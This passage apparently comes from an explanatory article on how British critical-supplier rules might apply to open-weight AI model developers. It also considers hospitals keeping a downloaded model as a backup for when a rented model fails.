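Open-weight models also fit poorly into the new rules. Under the British policy paper, a critical supplier must provide goods or services directly to a regulated organisation. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download has no contract with a power company that uses it, and may not know about the use. But Smith argues that the government's amended bill could reach such a developer. If Smith is right, some developers might not release their models in Britain, which would remove one of the few alternatives to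 renting access to one.

The case for open-weight models is stronger for backups than for everyday use. A group of hospitals could keep a tested copy on shared computers and turn it on when the rented model failed. It might be less accurate, but it would keep working through an outage, a bankruptcy or a withdrawal order, provided that the computers did not depend on the cloud that had failed. The hospitals would have to pay for machines that mostly sat idle, with enough capacity for every member to switch to the backup at once.
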